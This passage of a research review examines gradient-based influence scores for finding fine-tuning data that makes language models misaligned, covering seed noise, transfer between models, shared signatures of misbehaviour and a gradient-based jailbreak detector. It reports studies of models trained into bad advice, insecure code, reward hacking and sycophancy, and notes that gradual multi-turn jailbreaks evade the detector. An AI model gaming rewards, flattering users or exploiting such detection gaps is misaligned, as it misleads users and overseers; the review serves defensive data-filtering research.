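| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 / 0.00 | 19% / 12% | 0.05 / 0.01 | 17% / 10% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 / 0.00 | 26% / 27% | 0.07 / 0.01 | 33% / 32% |
| TracIn | 0.83 / 0.94 | 56% / 63% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 79% / 70% |
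| Gradient dot product | 0.66 / 0.91 | 59% / 63% | 0.77 / 0.87 | 82% / 75% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 / 0.82 | 55% / 35% | 0.96 / 0.88 | 71% / 50% |

A new batch size had similar effects.

Leave-one-out retraining removes one training image, trains again from the same initial weights and records the change in the test image's loss. Here the changes measured with different seeds had almost nothing in common, although researchers often treat them as the correct values for influence scores to approximate. The effect of a single image is apparently too small to distinguish from the other effects of retraining, which is a good reason to test scores by removing hundreds of examples at a time.

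Influence functions were just as unstable. K and Søgaard could invert the exact Hessian only after adding a small constant, and small changes to this constant changed the scores a lot. Gradient similarity needs no such constant and was much steadier.

K and Søgaard call all the methods extremely sensitive. The rank correlations for TracIn and gradient similarity suggest less sensitivity, but probably in part because about half the training images show the same character as the test image and tend to score higher. As with the pool of math problems and general instructions, this division alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.75 but a top-tenth overlap of only 20%. With new initial weights, the actual overlaps were between 35% and 63%, so the scores captured more than the character. Still, many of the images a filter removed would have changed with the seed.

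### Why fine-tuning should be steadier

Networks that start from different random weights can learn different features, so an example that helps one network learn a useful feature may do little for another. Fine-tuning runs start from the same model, so they share most of their features. The seed changes only the order of the data and, with LoRA, the adapter's initial weights.

The adapter's initial weights may matter little early in training. The adapter's matrix B starts at zero, so at first only B has a nonzero gradient, GAᵀ, where A is random and G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. A new seed therefore applies a new random projection to the same G, and random projections roughly preserve dot products. Later, different data orders move the runs apart, but fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, which limits how far apart the runs can get.

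The order of the training data can still matter a lot for a single example's influence score. *f-INE* trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. An image that scored high when it came early scored much lower when it came later.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

If the same data can produce many different models, a single number may not describe an example's influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data affect the whole distribution of a model's outputs over training runs. Some examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

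*f-INE* gives an illustration. Suppose removing example x always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing example y raises it by one point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the others. The average effect is the same, but someone who trains once should remove x, while someone who trains many times and keeps the best model should remove y.

The researchers therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can tell training with an example from training without it. Such a test can make two kinds of error, with rates α (it wrongly concludes that the example was missing) and β (it fails to notice that the example was missing). The influence is

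μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The two cases are then as easy to tell apart as two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. The researchers prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this single number approximately describes the whole trade-off between the two errors.

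Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retraining runs, so the method estimates it from the steps of one run:

1. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient similarity between the target and a random batch that includes the example, then do the same for a batch that leaves it out.
2. Subtract the corresponding similarity for a separately trained model, to remove trends that the runs share.
3. Try many thresholds for telling the two sets of similarities apart, and convert the error rates at each into μ.
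4. Keep the μ that is farthest from zero.

LESS, by contrast, averages an example's similarities over checkpoints. The researchers compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with 50 answers that were subtly negative about Joe Biden. *f-INE* ranked more than 60% of these answers in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS. One of the answers, a wistful story about Biden's childhood, scored 2.64 with *f-INE* but only 0.04 with LESS, because a few checkpoints with unusual similarities hardly changed the average.

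The scores also varied less over three seeds. The researchers divided the standard deviation of each example's score by the absolute value of its mean, and the average of this ratio was 64% lower than for LESS. However, the ratio is a poor measure of stability for a filter. If an example scores −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 with three seeds, the ratio is 2. Adding 1 to every example's score would lower it to 0.02 without changing the ranking. LESS averages cosines, which are often close to zero, while the new method keeps the most extreme μ, so part of the improvement may come from the scale of the scores. Better evidence comes from a small digit classifier, where the new method selected more similar sets of examples across data orders than TracIn or influence functions did.

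Also, the definition concerns variation between training runs, but the method measures variation between the steps of one run. An example whose influence changes systematically during training could therefore look noisy even if every run repeated the same pattern.

### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo and colleagues tested different seeds on three data sets of 6,000 examples each, in which an assistant gives wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. For each data set, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with a LoRA adapter for one pass over 5,900 examples, then scored every example against their contrast of misaligned and aligned answers. To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model 12 times, once for each combination of four initializations and three data orders.

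Removing a random fifth of the career advice barely changed the model's misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. With 12 runs of 440 answers each, random sampling of answers adds a standard error of at most 0.7 points. Differences between seeds add more error, but the effects are probably real.

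The rise to 55% is odd, since every example contains bad advice. The least influential examples seem to counteract the others when they are in the same data set, but a model trained only on them still became misaligned. Paulo and colleagues also trained separate models on each tenth of the data. Misalignment mostly fell with each step from the most influential tenth to the least, so the middle of the ranking was informative too. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment and the least influential about 20 points less.

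These results used EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the curvature correction. EK-FAC did only slightly better than plain gradient cosines. An example's length and training loss were of little use.

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, did worse. It labeled all the bad advice as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the 20% ranked most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the 20% ranked least harmful raised it only to about 47%. In the mixed data set, WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly, yet filtering with EK-FAC left the model slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did. Recognizing bad advice is therefore not enough to identify the examples that cause the most misalignment.

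The most influential examples tended to be confidently absurd. In one, the assistant recommends explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples were often merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. A judge model's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but filtering by such ratings had less effect than filtering by influence. The influence score also partly measures how well an example teaches bad advice in general. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on all of it.

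The choice of questions for the target mattered little. Paulo and colleagues built targets from 22, 36 or all 44 questions, and training on each tenth of the resulting rankings gave very similar misalignment rates whichever target they used. A target built only from questions about the model's worldview also predicted misalignment on safety questions, and vice versa. These results were much steadier than the refusal scores of Habibi and colleagues, which depended heavily on the sample of prompts. Building the target by contrasting answers to the same question may partly explain the difference.

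### Different models, different rankings

Paulo and colleagues also computed gradient cosines for models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. Scores from different seeds of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Across different models, most correlations on the car advice were between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice they were weaker overall, and some were negative, especially for pairs with a small Llama model.

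The correlation between seeds is the noise ceiling for the correlation between models. If it is 0.8 for every model, the observed 0.3 to 0.6 between models corresponds to a true correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.75. The models' signatures have a good deal in common, but noise between seeds doesn't explain all of their differences.

Some models' scores could be noisier than this, since Paulo and colleagues give only one range for all seeds. But suppose one model's scores have a reliability of 0.8, meaning they correlate at 0.8 with a repeat. For noise alone to explain a correlation of 0.6 between two models, the other model's reliability would have to be just 0.45. To explain a correlation of 0.3, it would have to be 0.11. Noise can't explain the negative correlations, because it pulls a correlation toward zero, and with 5,900 examples chance would rarely push it more than 0.03 below zero.

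All of these figures describe rankings. They don't show that a gradient direction persists from seed to seed.

### Borrowing another model's scores

Scores borrowed from other models were also generally less useful for choosing which data to remove. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo's misalignment generally changed less than when they used OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they filtered data for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

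Scores computed with a different model still recovered a substantial part of the effect in many cases. Choosing a scoring model that was larger or from the same family didn't reliably help. Scores could also transfer well from model A to model B but poorly from B to A. A developer who wants to save compute by scoring data with a small model would therefore have to test that model with the specific target model.

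Model family seems to matter more in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. The study compared the top and bottom 1,600 examples for four models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Gemma3-4B partly reversed the ranking. Its bottom examples included 12.5% to 15.2% of the other models' top examples, also far more than chance.

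Luo and colleagues then retrained models on altered data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, even when the ranking came from the model being retrained. But replacing the selected examples' answers with abstentions or with attempts to answer changed the model's behavior in the intended direction, and by more than doing the same to random examples. This generally held when OLMo2-1B's ranking was used to select examples for retraining OLMo2-7B, Qwen3.5-2B or Gemma3-4B.

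One reason a ranking can transfer even though Gemma partly reverses it may be that rewriting depends less on the sign of the score. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and in OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by the absolute value of their scores worked about as well as using the signed scores. A ranking borrowed from another model may therefore identify examples that strongly affect a behavior without showing whether they promote or suppress it. That is enough for rewriting answers, but deleting examples requires the right sign.

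The failure of deletion seems to conflict with the results on bad advice, but differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a data set in which every example taught the misbehavior, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted at most 5% of a broad mixture. The rest of the mixture could have taught the model much the same thing as the deleted examples.

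Su and colleagues found no benefit when they used Qwen3-4B's gradients to select math training data, balanced by source and prompt length, for Mistral-7B. Mistral solved 39.7% of the test problems, compared with 42.7% after training on random data. The same kind of selection had clearly beaten random data when they trained Qwen itself. Mistral's three-point loss could easily be noise, since changing the seed had shifted Qwen's results by up to nine points.

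### Swapping the harmful answers

When two models rank examples differently, the gradients may differ, or the target may. Paulo and colleagues sampled the target answers from the misaligned model itself, so a change of model can change both. Reddy and colleagues isolated the target. They kept the scoring model fixed and replaced its own harmful answers with those of another misaligned model. The table shows how well the scores separated insecure from secure code:

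| Scoring model | AUC with harmful answers from its own family | AUC with harmful answers from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |

For the fine-tuned Mistral, it hardly mattered which model had written the harmful answers. For the fine-tuned Qwen, the AUC fell to 0.247.

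An AUC of 0.247 is far below chance. It means that a random secure example outscored a random insecure one 75% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.753, which is better than the 0.604 from Qwen's own answers. The gradients therefore still contain plenty of information about which code is insecure, but the scores have the wrong sign. A filter that used them would remove the secure code first, and nobody could tell that the sign was wrong without labeled examples.

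Features that the answers share could cause such a reversal. Reddy and colleagues subtracted nothing from the target, so whatever is typical of Mistral's writing also counts toward the score. Suppose the first entry of a gradient reflects style and the second reflects harm. Insecure code has the gradient (−1, 1) and secure code has (1, 0). With a target of (0, 1), insecure code scores 1 and secure code scores 0. If Mistral's style changes the target to (2, 1), insecure code scores −1 and secure code scores 2. Subtracting the gradient of harmless Mistral answers, say (2, 0), from the target would restore the right order.

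This can't fully explain the reversal, however, because scoring the code against the same Mistral answers with the original Qwen gave an AUC of 0.535. The reversal appeared only with the fine-tuned weights. Mistral's answers and Qwen's fine-tuning seem to have produced it together. A contrast with harmless answers would show how much of it comes from style.

Reddy and colleagues' full series of unmodified Qwen coding models includes a drop at the largest size:

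| Weights (billions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.507 |
| 3 | 0.549 |
| 7 | 0.573 |
| 14 | 0.590 |
| 32 | 0.552 |

They suggest that the signal may sometimes be sharper in small or medium-sized models than in the largest ones. The evidence is thin, since the AUC rises with size at every step except the last. The final drop, from 0.590 to 0.552, is too large to come from the choice of code examples, but a new sample of harmful answers might move the AUC by a few hundredths. Even if the AUCs were similar, the models might rank different examples highly.

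These results concern the indirect link between insecure code and general misbehavior. In their larger filtering experiment on ordinary fine-tuning data, Reddy and colleagues successfully used one small model to score data for several others.

### Averaging and grouping

The obvious remedy for seed noise is to average the scores from several seeds. If scores from two seeds correlate at r and their errors are independent, averages over two separate groups of n seeds should correlate at

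nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Paulo and colleagues found an r of roughly 0.8, at which averaging over four seeds gives 0.94. If r is zero, averaging over more seeds doesn't help.

K and Søgaard tested this with two separate groups of 20 models. The table shows the top-tenth overlap between two single models and between the two averages, again for digits and then letters:

| Score | Single models | Averages over 20 models |
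|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 62% / 61% | 82% / 83% |
| Gradient dot product | 58% / 65% | 87% / 78% |
| Gradient cosine | 62% / 35% | 89% / 62% |
| Influence functions | 29% / 25% | 29% / 27% |

Averaging helped gradient similarity and TracIn a great deal but hardly helped influence functions. The formula can overestimate the linear correlation between the averages. For the dot product on letters, it predicts 0.96, but K and Søgaard measured only 0.87. For the cosine on digits, its prediction of 0.996 matched their measurement.

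Averaging over seeds can't make different models' rankings the same. Suppose two models' scores correlate at 0.6, and each model's scores correlate at 0.8 with those from another seed of the same model. Averaging over four seeds of each model would raise the correlation between the models only to about 0.7, and the remaining disagreement would come mostly from differences between the models. Averaging is therefore most useful when the scoring model and the final model start from the same weights. With LoRA, a few extra fine-tuning runs may be practical.

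Another remedy is to score groups of examples instead of single ones. If two examples teach the same thing, one run may give more credit to the first and another run to the second, while their total stays about the same. *From Behavior to Provenance* tested this on a small model for tabular data. The researchers generated 5,000 training tasks and recorded the process behind each one, such as whether it involved missing values or a misleading shortcut. They then compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints, first for single tasks and then for the processes:

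| Score | Rank correlation for single tasks | Rank correlation for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK, another gradient-based method | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but only modestly. If the errors were independent across tasks, averaging over hundreds of tasks should have removed nearly all of the error. Either tasks from the same process share much of their error, or the true differences between the groups are also small. The influence functions were far more stable here than in K and Søgaard's experiments, so influence functions aren't always unstable.

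Grouping also discards the differences between examples from the same source. In the bad-advice experiments, all the training examples came from one source, so a filter could use only those differences.

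## Do related kinds of misbehavior share a signature?

Developers have examples of the misbehavior they know about, but they also want to catch kinds they haven't seen. A signature built from bad medical advice helps with this only if other misbehavior, such as bad financial advice or reward hacking, pushes the weights in a similar direction.

Two misbehaviors can have something in common in three ways:

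- **Gradients:** training on either one pushes the weights in a similar direction.
- **Activations:** both change the model's internal activations in a similar way.
- **Behavior:** training on one makes the other more likely.

Gradient-based filters rely on the first. Most of the evidence is about the other two, and neither implies the first.

A single layer of a network shows why. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The gradient for one example is e xᵀ, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore

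(e₁ · e₂)(x₁ · x₂).

Suppose a medical example has the input (1, 0), a financial example has the input (0, 1), and both have the same e, so they push the layer's output in the same direction. Their gradients have a cosine of 0 because their inputs are perpendicular. But a training step on either example shifts the layer's activations on a general question with the input (1, 1) by −ηe, so the two shifts have a cosine of 1.

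Behavior is more closely linked to gradients, but only over one small training step. A step on medical advice makes a bad financial answer more likely only if the gradients of the two have a positive dot product. Over a whole run, these dot products add up, so the total can be large even if every cosine is tiny. Dot products that are zero at the start can also become positive later. For example, Nadaf's misalignment margin rose quickly even though the first step on insecure code was nearly perpendicular to the margin's gradient.

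### Identical code, different requests

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's gradients on 400 insecure-code examples with its gradients on 400 educational examples, which have the same answers but more innocent requests. Giordani took gradients only for the last attention layer's output matrix (about 26 million weights), centered them, and plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of examples. Gradients from the same data set were often similar, while those from different data sets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani concludes that the two framings may push the model in opposing directions.

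Giordani's centering makes it impossible to tell whether related kinds of misbehavior share a signature. When two data sets are the same size, subtracting their overall average gradient always leaves their individual averages pointing in opposite directions, however similar they were before. Giordani's description could also mean centering the columns of the similarity matrix, which has much the same effect. Each column then averages zero, so if entries within a data set are mostly positive, those between data sets have to be mostly negative.

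The blocks in the matrix still show that the request changes the gradient in a consistent way. The reason could be intent, but it could also be wording. The educational requests that Giordani prints are longer than the ordinary ones and end with a note that the code will intentionally contain vulnerabilities. Giordani found similar blocks in the losses on the first 64 tokens of the answers, so the model's errors already differ between the two framings, as one would expect if the note makes the vulnerabilities easier to predict. Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the data sets could be responsible. Adding an irrelevant note of the same length to the ordinary requests would help to separate the explanations.

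Giordani also plots the matrix for the base model, before instruction tuning, but gives no numbers for either model and doesn't discuss how they differ. The comparison matters for Giordani's main hypothesis, that insecure code erodes the alignment added by instruction tuning. If the base model's matrix has the same blocks, that alignment can't be producing them.

### One reference for many jailbreaks

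Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a safety-trained model to produce harmful content. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, built a detector on the observation that different jailbreak prompts produce similar gradients on some of the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. Pair each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compute the gradient.
2. Cut the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B.
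3. Average the gradients of two unsafe prompts to get a reference for each slice.
4. Keep the slices on which the unsafe prompts' average cosine with the reference exceeds that of two safe prompts by more than 1.
5. Score a new prompt by its average cosine with the reference over these slices.

No cosine exceeds 1, so a gap above 1 means the safe prompts have a negative cosine with the reference. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns passed.

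A detector given two unsafe prompts could recognize many others. On a set of real user prompts, its average precision was 0.755, compared with 0.635 for Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. On a second set, the detector scored 0.936 and Llama Guard 0.889.

However, these gradients may be similar because they all come from the same answer, "Sure", rather than because the prompts are all harmful. If the model would refuse a prompt, "Sure" is an unlikely answer, and making it more likely could require much the same change in the weights whether the prompt is about fraud or weapons. The reference would then be a signature of overcoming refusals, and might be of little use for detecting misbehaviors that the model doesn't refuse, such as flattering a user or overwriting a test.

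In a follow-up, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) applied the detector to conversations by scoring each user message and keeping the highest score. On Llama 3.1 8B, it separated 537 human-written attacks from 2,000 real harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.81. The same reference worked for several attack tactics, though not equally well, with AUCs ranging from 0.76 to 0.90.

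The detector failed on a different family of attacks, in which another model gradually leads the conversation toward a harmful answer. The AUC for 149 successful attacks was 0.50, and it fell to 0.31 when the detector scored three consecutive messages together. One reason is that the user's messages in these attacks look harmless and the detector isn't given the attacked model's replies. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the harmful replies have unrelated gradients.

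Conversation length may also have lowered the AUC. The gradual attacks averaged only about three user messages, whereas the harmless conversations matched the length of the human-written attacks, which were often longer. The highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of three, so longer harmless conversations would tend to score higher. But length can't be the whole explanation, because scoring each conversation once as a single text gave an AUC of 0.32.

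With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC on the human-written attacks was only 0.55 to 0.59, even with a reference built for that model. Whether a usable shared signature exists at all seems to depend on the model.

The choice of harmless examples affected detection as much as the choice of harmful ones. Scoring three messages at a time gave an AUC of 0.98 against polished synthetic conversations but 0.76 against real ones. In a small pilot, Sheta and Masoudi removed the directions that harmless conversations have in common, and the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Such corrections can therefore remove some of the signal along with the background.

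*Grad Detect* (2026) describes a similar method for finding hallucinations, which feeds each layer's cosine similarities with reference gradients into a classifier. The choice of reference category made little difference to accuracy, so reference gradients can apparently be useful as fixed points of comparison even if they aren't signatures of the behavior.

### Similar gradients can mean similar formats

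Two misbehaviors' gradients could also be similar because the answers share a form. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content by writing the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: yes-or-no judgments, a choice among four options, and JSON, a structured data format. They computed gradients for 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting data sets.

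They measured the average cosine between examples from data sets A and B, then corrected it for noise:

corrected cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) c(B, B)).

Here c(A, A) is the average cosine between different examples in A. If the average cosine is 0.1 within each data set and 0.04 between the two data sets, the corrected value is 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, and about zero between versions of the same benchmark in two different classes. This pattern held for eight models from four families, and from early pretraining to the finished chat model. LESS, which selects training data by gradient similarity, also tended to select data in the target's format. When the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the full pool.

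This could make kinds of misbehavior look more or less alike than they are. Bad medical and bad financial advice may have similar gradients only because both are paragraphs of advice, while bad advice and insecure code may have perpendicular gradients even if they have something harmful in common. The effect is probably weaker for long answers than for the short ones in these experiments, since an answer like "B" or "True" is nearly all format. Contrasting bad answers with good ones in the same format, as Paulo and colleagues did, should remove much of the effect.

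Two misbehaviors that produce nearly perpendicular weight changes may still be related, because closely related harmless skills can do the same. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) compared LoRA adapters trained on two sets of math word problems and found almost no similarity between their weight changes. *ACLArena* (2026) trained one model on four ordinary domains in sequence. The cumulative changes after two of the domains had a cosine of 0.98, but only because the later change included the earlier one. The changes from each domain's own training had cosines of at most 0.004. Even a cosine of 0.004 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003.

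Overlapping subspaces don't by themselves show that two misbehaviors share a signature, because subspaces can overlap for any task. Nadaf reports that Arturi and colleagues found in 2025 that different narrow misalignment tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. But Kaushik and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, examined more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, and found shared low-dimensional subspaces whatever the task. Two misbehaviors share something specific only if their subspaces overlap more than those of harmless fine-tunes do. Even then, their signatures may differ, because different directions can lie in the same subspace, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do in the plane.

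### Shared activation directions

Activations give the strongest evidence that different bad data sets have something in common. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several misaligned models by subtracting the average activations of aligned answers from those of misaligned answers. Directions from models trained on different data sets had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other.

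Nadaf found similar agreement with another measure in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Nadaf measured how each model's activations differed from the original model's, then removed the component common to all fine-tuning. Agreement between the remaining shifts averaged 0.90 and was at least 0.84 in all 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

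Random adapters are a weak control because they haven't learned anything. Adapters trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would learn the same topics and a similar style of answer, so their activation shifts might also agree well. Without a comparison to such adapters, we can't tell how much of the 0.90 is due to the advice being bad.

Another of Nadaf's experiments does include harmless controls. In it, the original model read the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless writer and once after a description of a careful one. The answer's tokens were identical, so any difference in their activations came from the description. Nadaf summarized these differences with a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). The subspaces for different domains had an overlap of 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and 0.0008 is the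 overlap expected by chance.

But the overlap was 0.80 for differences in writing style, such as formal versus casual, and 0.46 for differences in topic. Sharing across domains is therefore not unique to misbehavior. Nadaf argues that recklessness is still distinct from style, because the overlap between their shared subspaces is only 0.18.

Giordani's evidence for a shared activation direction is less convincing. Giordani used singular value decomposition to extract the main directions in which instruction tuning had changed the model's last-layer activations, for insecure code and for toxic answers. The second direction for code closely matched the first for toxic answers. When Giordani replaced the toxic answers with refusals of the same requests, the same direction gave a strongly negative cosine, which Giordani takes as a sign that refusals are its opposite. But singular value decomposition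 gives each direction an arbitrary sign, so a strongly negative cosine is as much a match as a strongly positive one. The direction may therefore reflect something that toxic answers and refusals share.

Nor do all misbehaviors share a direction. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on advice that is fine in its own context but harmful in another:

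| Training data | Misbehavior it produced | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Sex discrimination among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29–51% |
| Sharing or keeping research data | Violating users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 12–31% |
| Risky acts by animals or soldiers | Dangerous safety advice | 6–26% | 17–31% |

The researchers used Soligo and colleagues' method to extract three activation directions, which were nearly perpendicular to one another. Adding a direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, so the directions did affect behavior.

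The cosines may be low partly because each direction came from answers to questions about a different subject. Still, training a model on one kind of misbehavior mostly did not lead to the others. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate of privacy violations rose from 2.4% to 13.0% after training on risky acts, well below the 31.2% it reached after training on research data.

One way to reconcile these results is to treat bad medical, financial and sports advice as the same misbehavior, careless or malicious advising, on different topics. Ignoring privacy and discriminating by sex are different habits, and a model can pick up one without becoming a bad adviser in general. If so, misbehaviors would be related when they suggest the same kind of character, even on different subjects.

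Even a strongly shared activation direction may be a poor guide to gradients. Nadaf prevented broad misalignment by removing the reckless-writer subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, but removing it from the weight gradients had no effect. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that gradients can produce the shared change in activations through weight changes that don't point along it.

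### Training on one, getting another

Nadaf also tested how much training in one domain affects another. Training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment margin on medical questions by 51 nats, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11 nats. Nadaf excluded the sports model because its domain had too few test questions.

These figures probably overstate the transfer of misbehavior, because almost any fine-tuning raises this margin. Fine-tuning on educational code raised it by 35 nats on general questions. Nadaf doesn't report how much fine-tuning on good financial advice changed it on the medical questions, so the rise of 11 nats in particular could be an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

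A larger experiment did include such a control. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens and spread it over four domains, then measured the log-probability of misaligned answers to general questions:

| Training | Rise in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Bad data from four domains | 128.2 |
| Harmless data from four domains | 115.2 |
| Four adapters trained on one bad domain each, then added together | 115.6 |

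Training on the bad domains together thus produced an effect about 13 nats larger than training on harmless data or adding the adapters. This suggests that the domains reinforce one another during training, but the result depends on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the log-probability of aligned answers, which also rose, the mixture scored 9 nats below the added adapters and only 6 nats above harmless data.

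Training on financial and sports advice together raised log-probabilities by about 6 nats more than adding their separately trained adapters did. The two pairs that included code produced no extra rise. Yet a judge model rated 41% of answers misaligned after training on one of those pairs, code and financial advice, compared with 27% for all four domains and an average of 15% for single domains. The rate for harmless data from four domains was 1%. The judge's ratings clearly separate bad data from harmless data, but they don't confirm the pattern of reinforcement in the log-probabilities.

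Reward hacking also transfers between tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit a reward model, the network that scores answers in reinforcement learning. A model they rewarded only for gaming coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

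The same researchers trained a classifier, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's activations, then tested it on kinds of exploit it had not trained on. Detection transferred fairly well between sycophancy and padding answers with extra length, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUCs for code gaming were only 0.55 to 0.62. This tests transfer across behaviors, but with activations rather than gradients. A model that learned code gaming also became more sycophantic, even though detection transferred poorly between the two exploits, so transfer in behavior doesn't guarantee transfer in detection.

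### A test across misbehaviors

No published experiment seems to have used the gradient signature of one specific misbehavior, such as a reward-hacking loophole, sycophancy or a backdoor (misbehavior that a hidden trigger sets off), to detect another. Wang and colleagues used gradients to find reward hacking in three tasks, but they clustered each task separately.

The closest gradient experiments start from a general disposition and look for the data that cause it. Reddy and colleagues used the gradients of misaligned answers to find insecure code, and the AUC ranged from 0.247 to 0.865 depending on the model and on who wrote the answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) scored several data sets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong math answers, by their influence on two traits, evil and sycophancy. Removing the data with the highest scores for evil and then measuring sycophancy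 would come close to the missing test of whether related kinds of misbehavior share a signature.

A fuller version would fill in a matrix with a row for each signature and a column for each behavior. It could include hard-coded test answers, overwritten tests, sycophancy, bad medical advice and a backdoor. For each behavior, researchers would collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one good, of similar length and format. They would use half of the pairs to compute the signature:

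sᵢ = average of g(bad answer) − g(good answer) for behavior i.

The entry in row i and column j would be the share of behavior j's remaining pairs in which the bad answer's gradient has a higher dot product with sᵢ than the good answer's gradient. Chance is 0.5. The diagonal shows how well each signature detects its own behavior, which sets a realistic ceiling for the other entries in that column. If the sycophancy signature picks out the sycophantic answer in 80% of pairs and the hard-coding signature does so in 75%, the two share most of what is useful for detection. An entry of 0.2 would mean that the signature usually picks out the good answer instead.

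Several choices would determine whether the matrix means anything:

- **Harmless contrasts.** Some rows and columns should contrast formal with casual answers, or confident with hesitant ones. If the signature of confidence also finds bad advice in 75% of pairs, a reward-hacking signature that does equally well hasn't necessarily detected harm.
- **Format.** At least one misbehavior should appear in two formats, for example bad medical advice as prose and as multiple choice. If its signature doesn't transfer between them, a failure to transfer to code says little about whether the misbehaviors are related.
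- **Centering.** Researchers who also compare the signatures' cosines should subtract an average estimated from harmless contrasts outside the comparison. Subtracting the average of k unrelated signatures of equal length from each of them gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five signatures.
- **The model's state.** The researchers should compute the whole matrix before and after the model learns each misbehavior. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning reversed the order in which Mistral's gradients ranked secure and insecure code.

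Suitable examples are becoming easier to find. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples of reward hacking and related behavior from eleven public data sets, with categories such as reward tampering and deception. But it keeps each source's original answer format, so researchers would first have to rewrite the examples or match them by format. Otherwise the matrix could reflect similar formats rather than similar misbehavior.

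## Can a filter built on a changing signature still work?

A filter only has to get most of the harmful examples into the part of the data it removes, so it doesn't need an exact ranking and can tolerate some drift and noise. How much it can tolerate depends on the AUC and on how much data a developer is willing to lose.

### From AUC to examples caught

Suppose the scores of good examples follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of bad examples follow the same curve shifted up by d. Then

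AUC = Φ(d/√2),

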